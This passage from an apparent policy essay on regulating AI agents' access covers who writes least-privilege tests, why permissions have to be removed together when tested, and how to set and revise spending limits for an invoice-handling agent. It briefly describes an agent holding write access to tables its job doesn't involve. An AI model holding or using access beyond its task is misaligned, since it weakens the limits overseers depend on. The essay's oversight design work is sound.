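Someone other than the people who want the access has to write the tests, as Shi and colleagues also require. Otherwise, the company could make a permission necessary by adding "updates the supplier's bank details" to the test. Removing permissions one at a time can also mislead the assessor. If the agent can fetch an invoice from either the mailbox or the shared drive, each permission will look unnecessary on its own, but removing both will stop the work. The assessor should therefore rerun the tests with all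 the proposed cuts in place.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners already recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges, but they don't specify a test. This one would give reviewers something to measure.

### Do fixed thresholds date too quickly?

A number written today may soon be wrong, which is the obvious objection to setting one and IMDA's reason for keeping its own framework open to revision. A $5,000 limit might be far too high for this year's agent and needlessly low for next year's, or the reverse if attackers improve faster than agents do.

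This is a good argument against putting $5,000 in a statute, but a much weaker one against making each company write down its own limit, under ceilings for particular uses that a regulator revises as the evidence changes. The objection doesn't affect the rest of the test, because even with a better model, an invoice agent doesn't need write access to seven tables that its job doesn't involve.

If an outdated limit is too low, people spend time approving payments the agent could have handled, but if it is too high, the company may lose money it can't recover. It is therefore reasonable to start with a low limit and raise it when the agent's record supports it.

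If companies choose their own limits, one could set a $5 million limit and still comply. The regulator would therefore need the power to reject a limit that the company can't justify from its own records. For example, a company whose largest invoice last year was $9,000 would find a $5 million limit very hard to justify.
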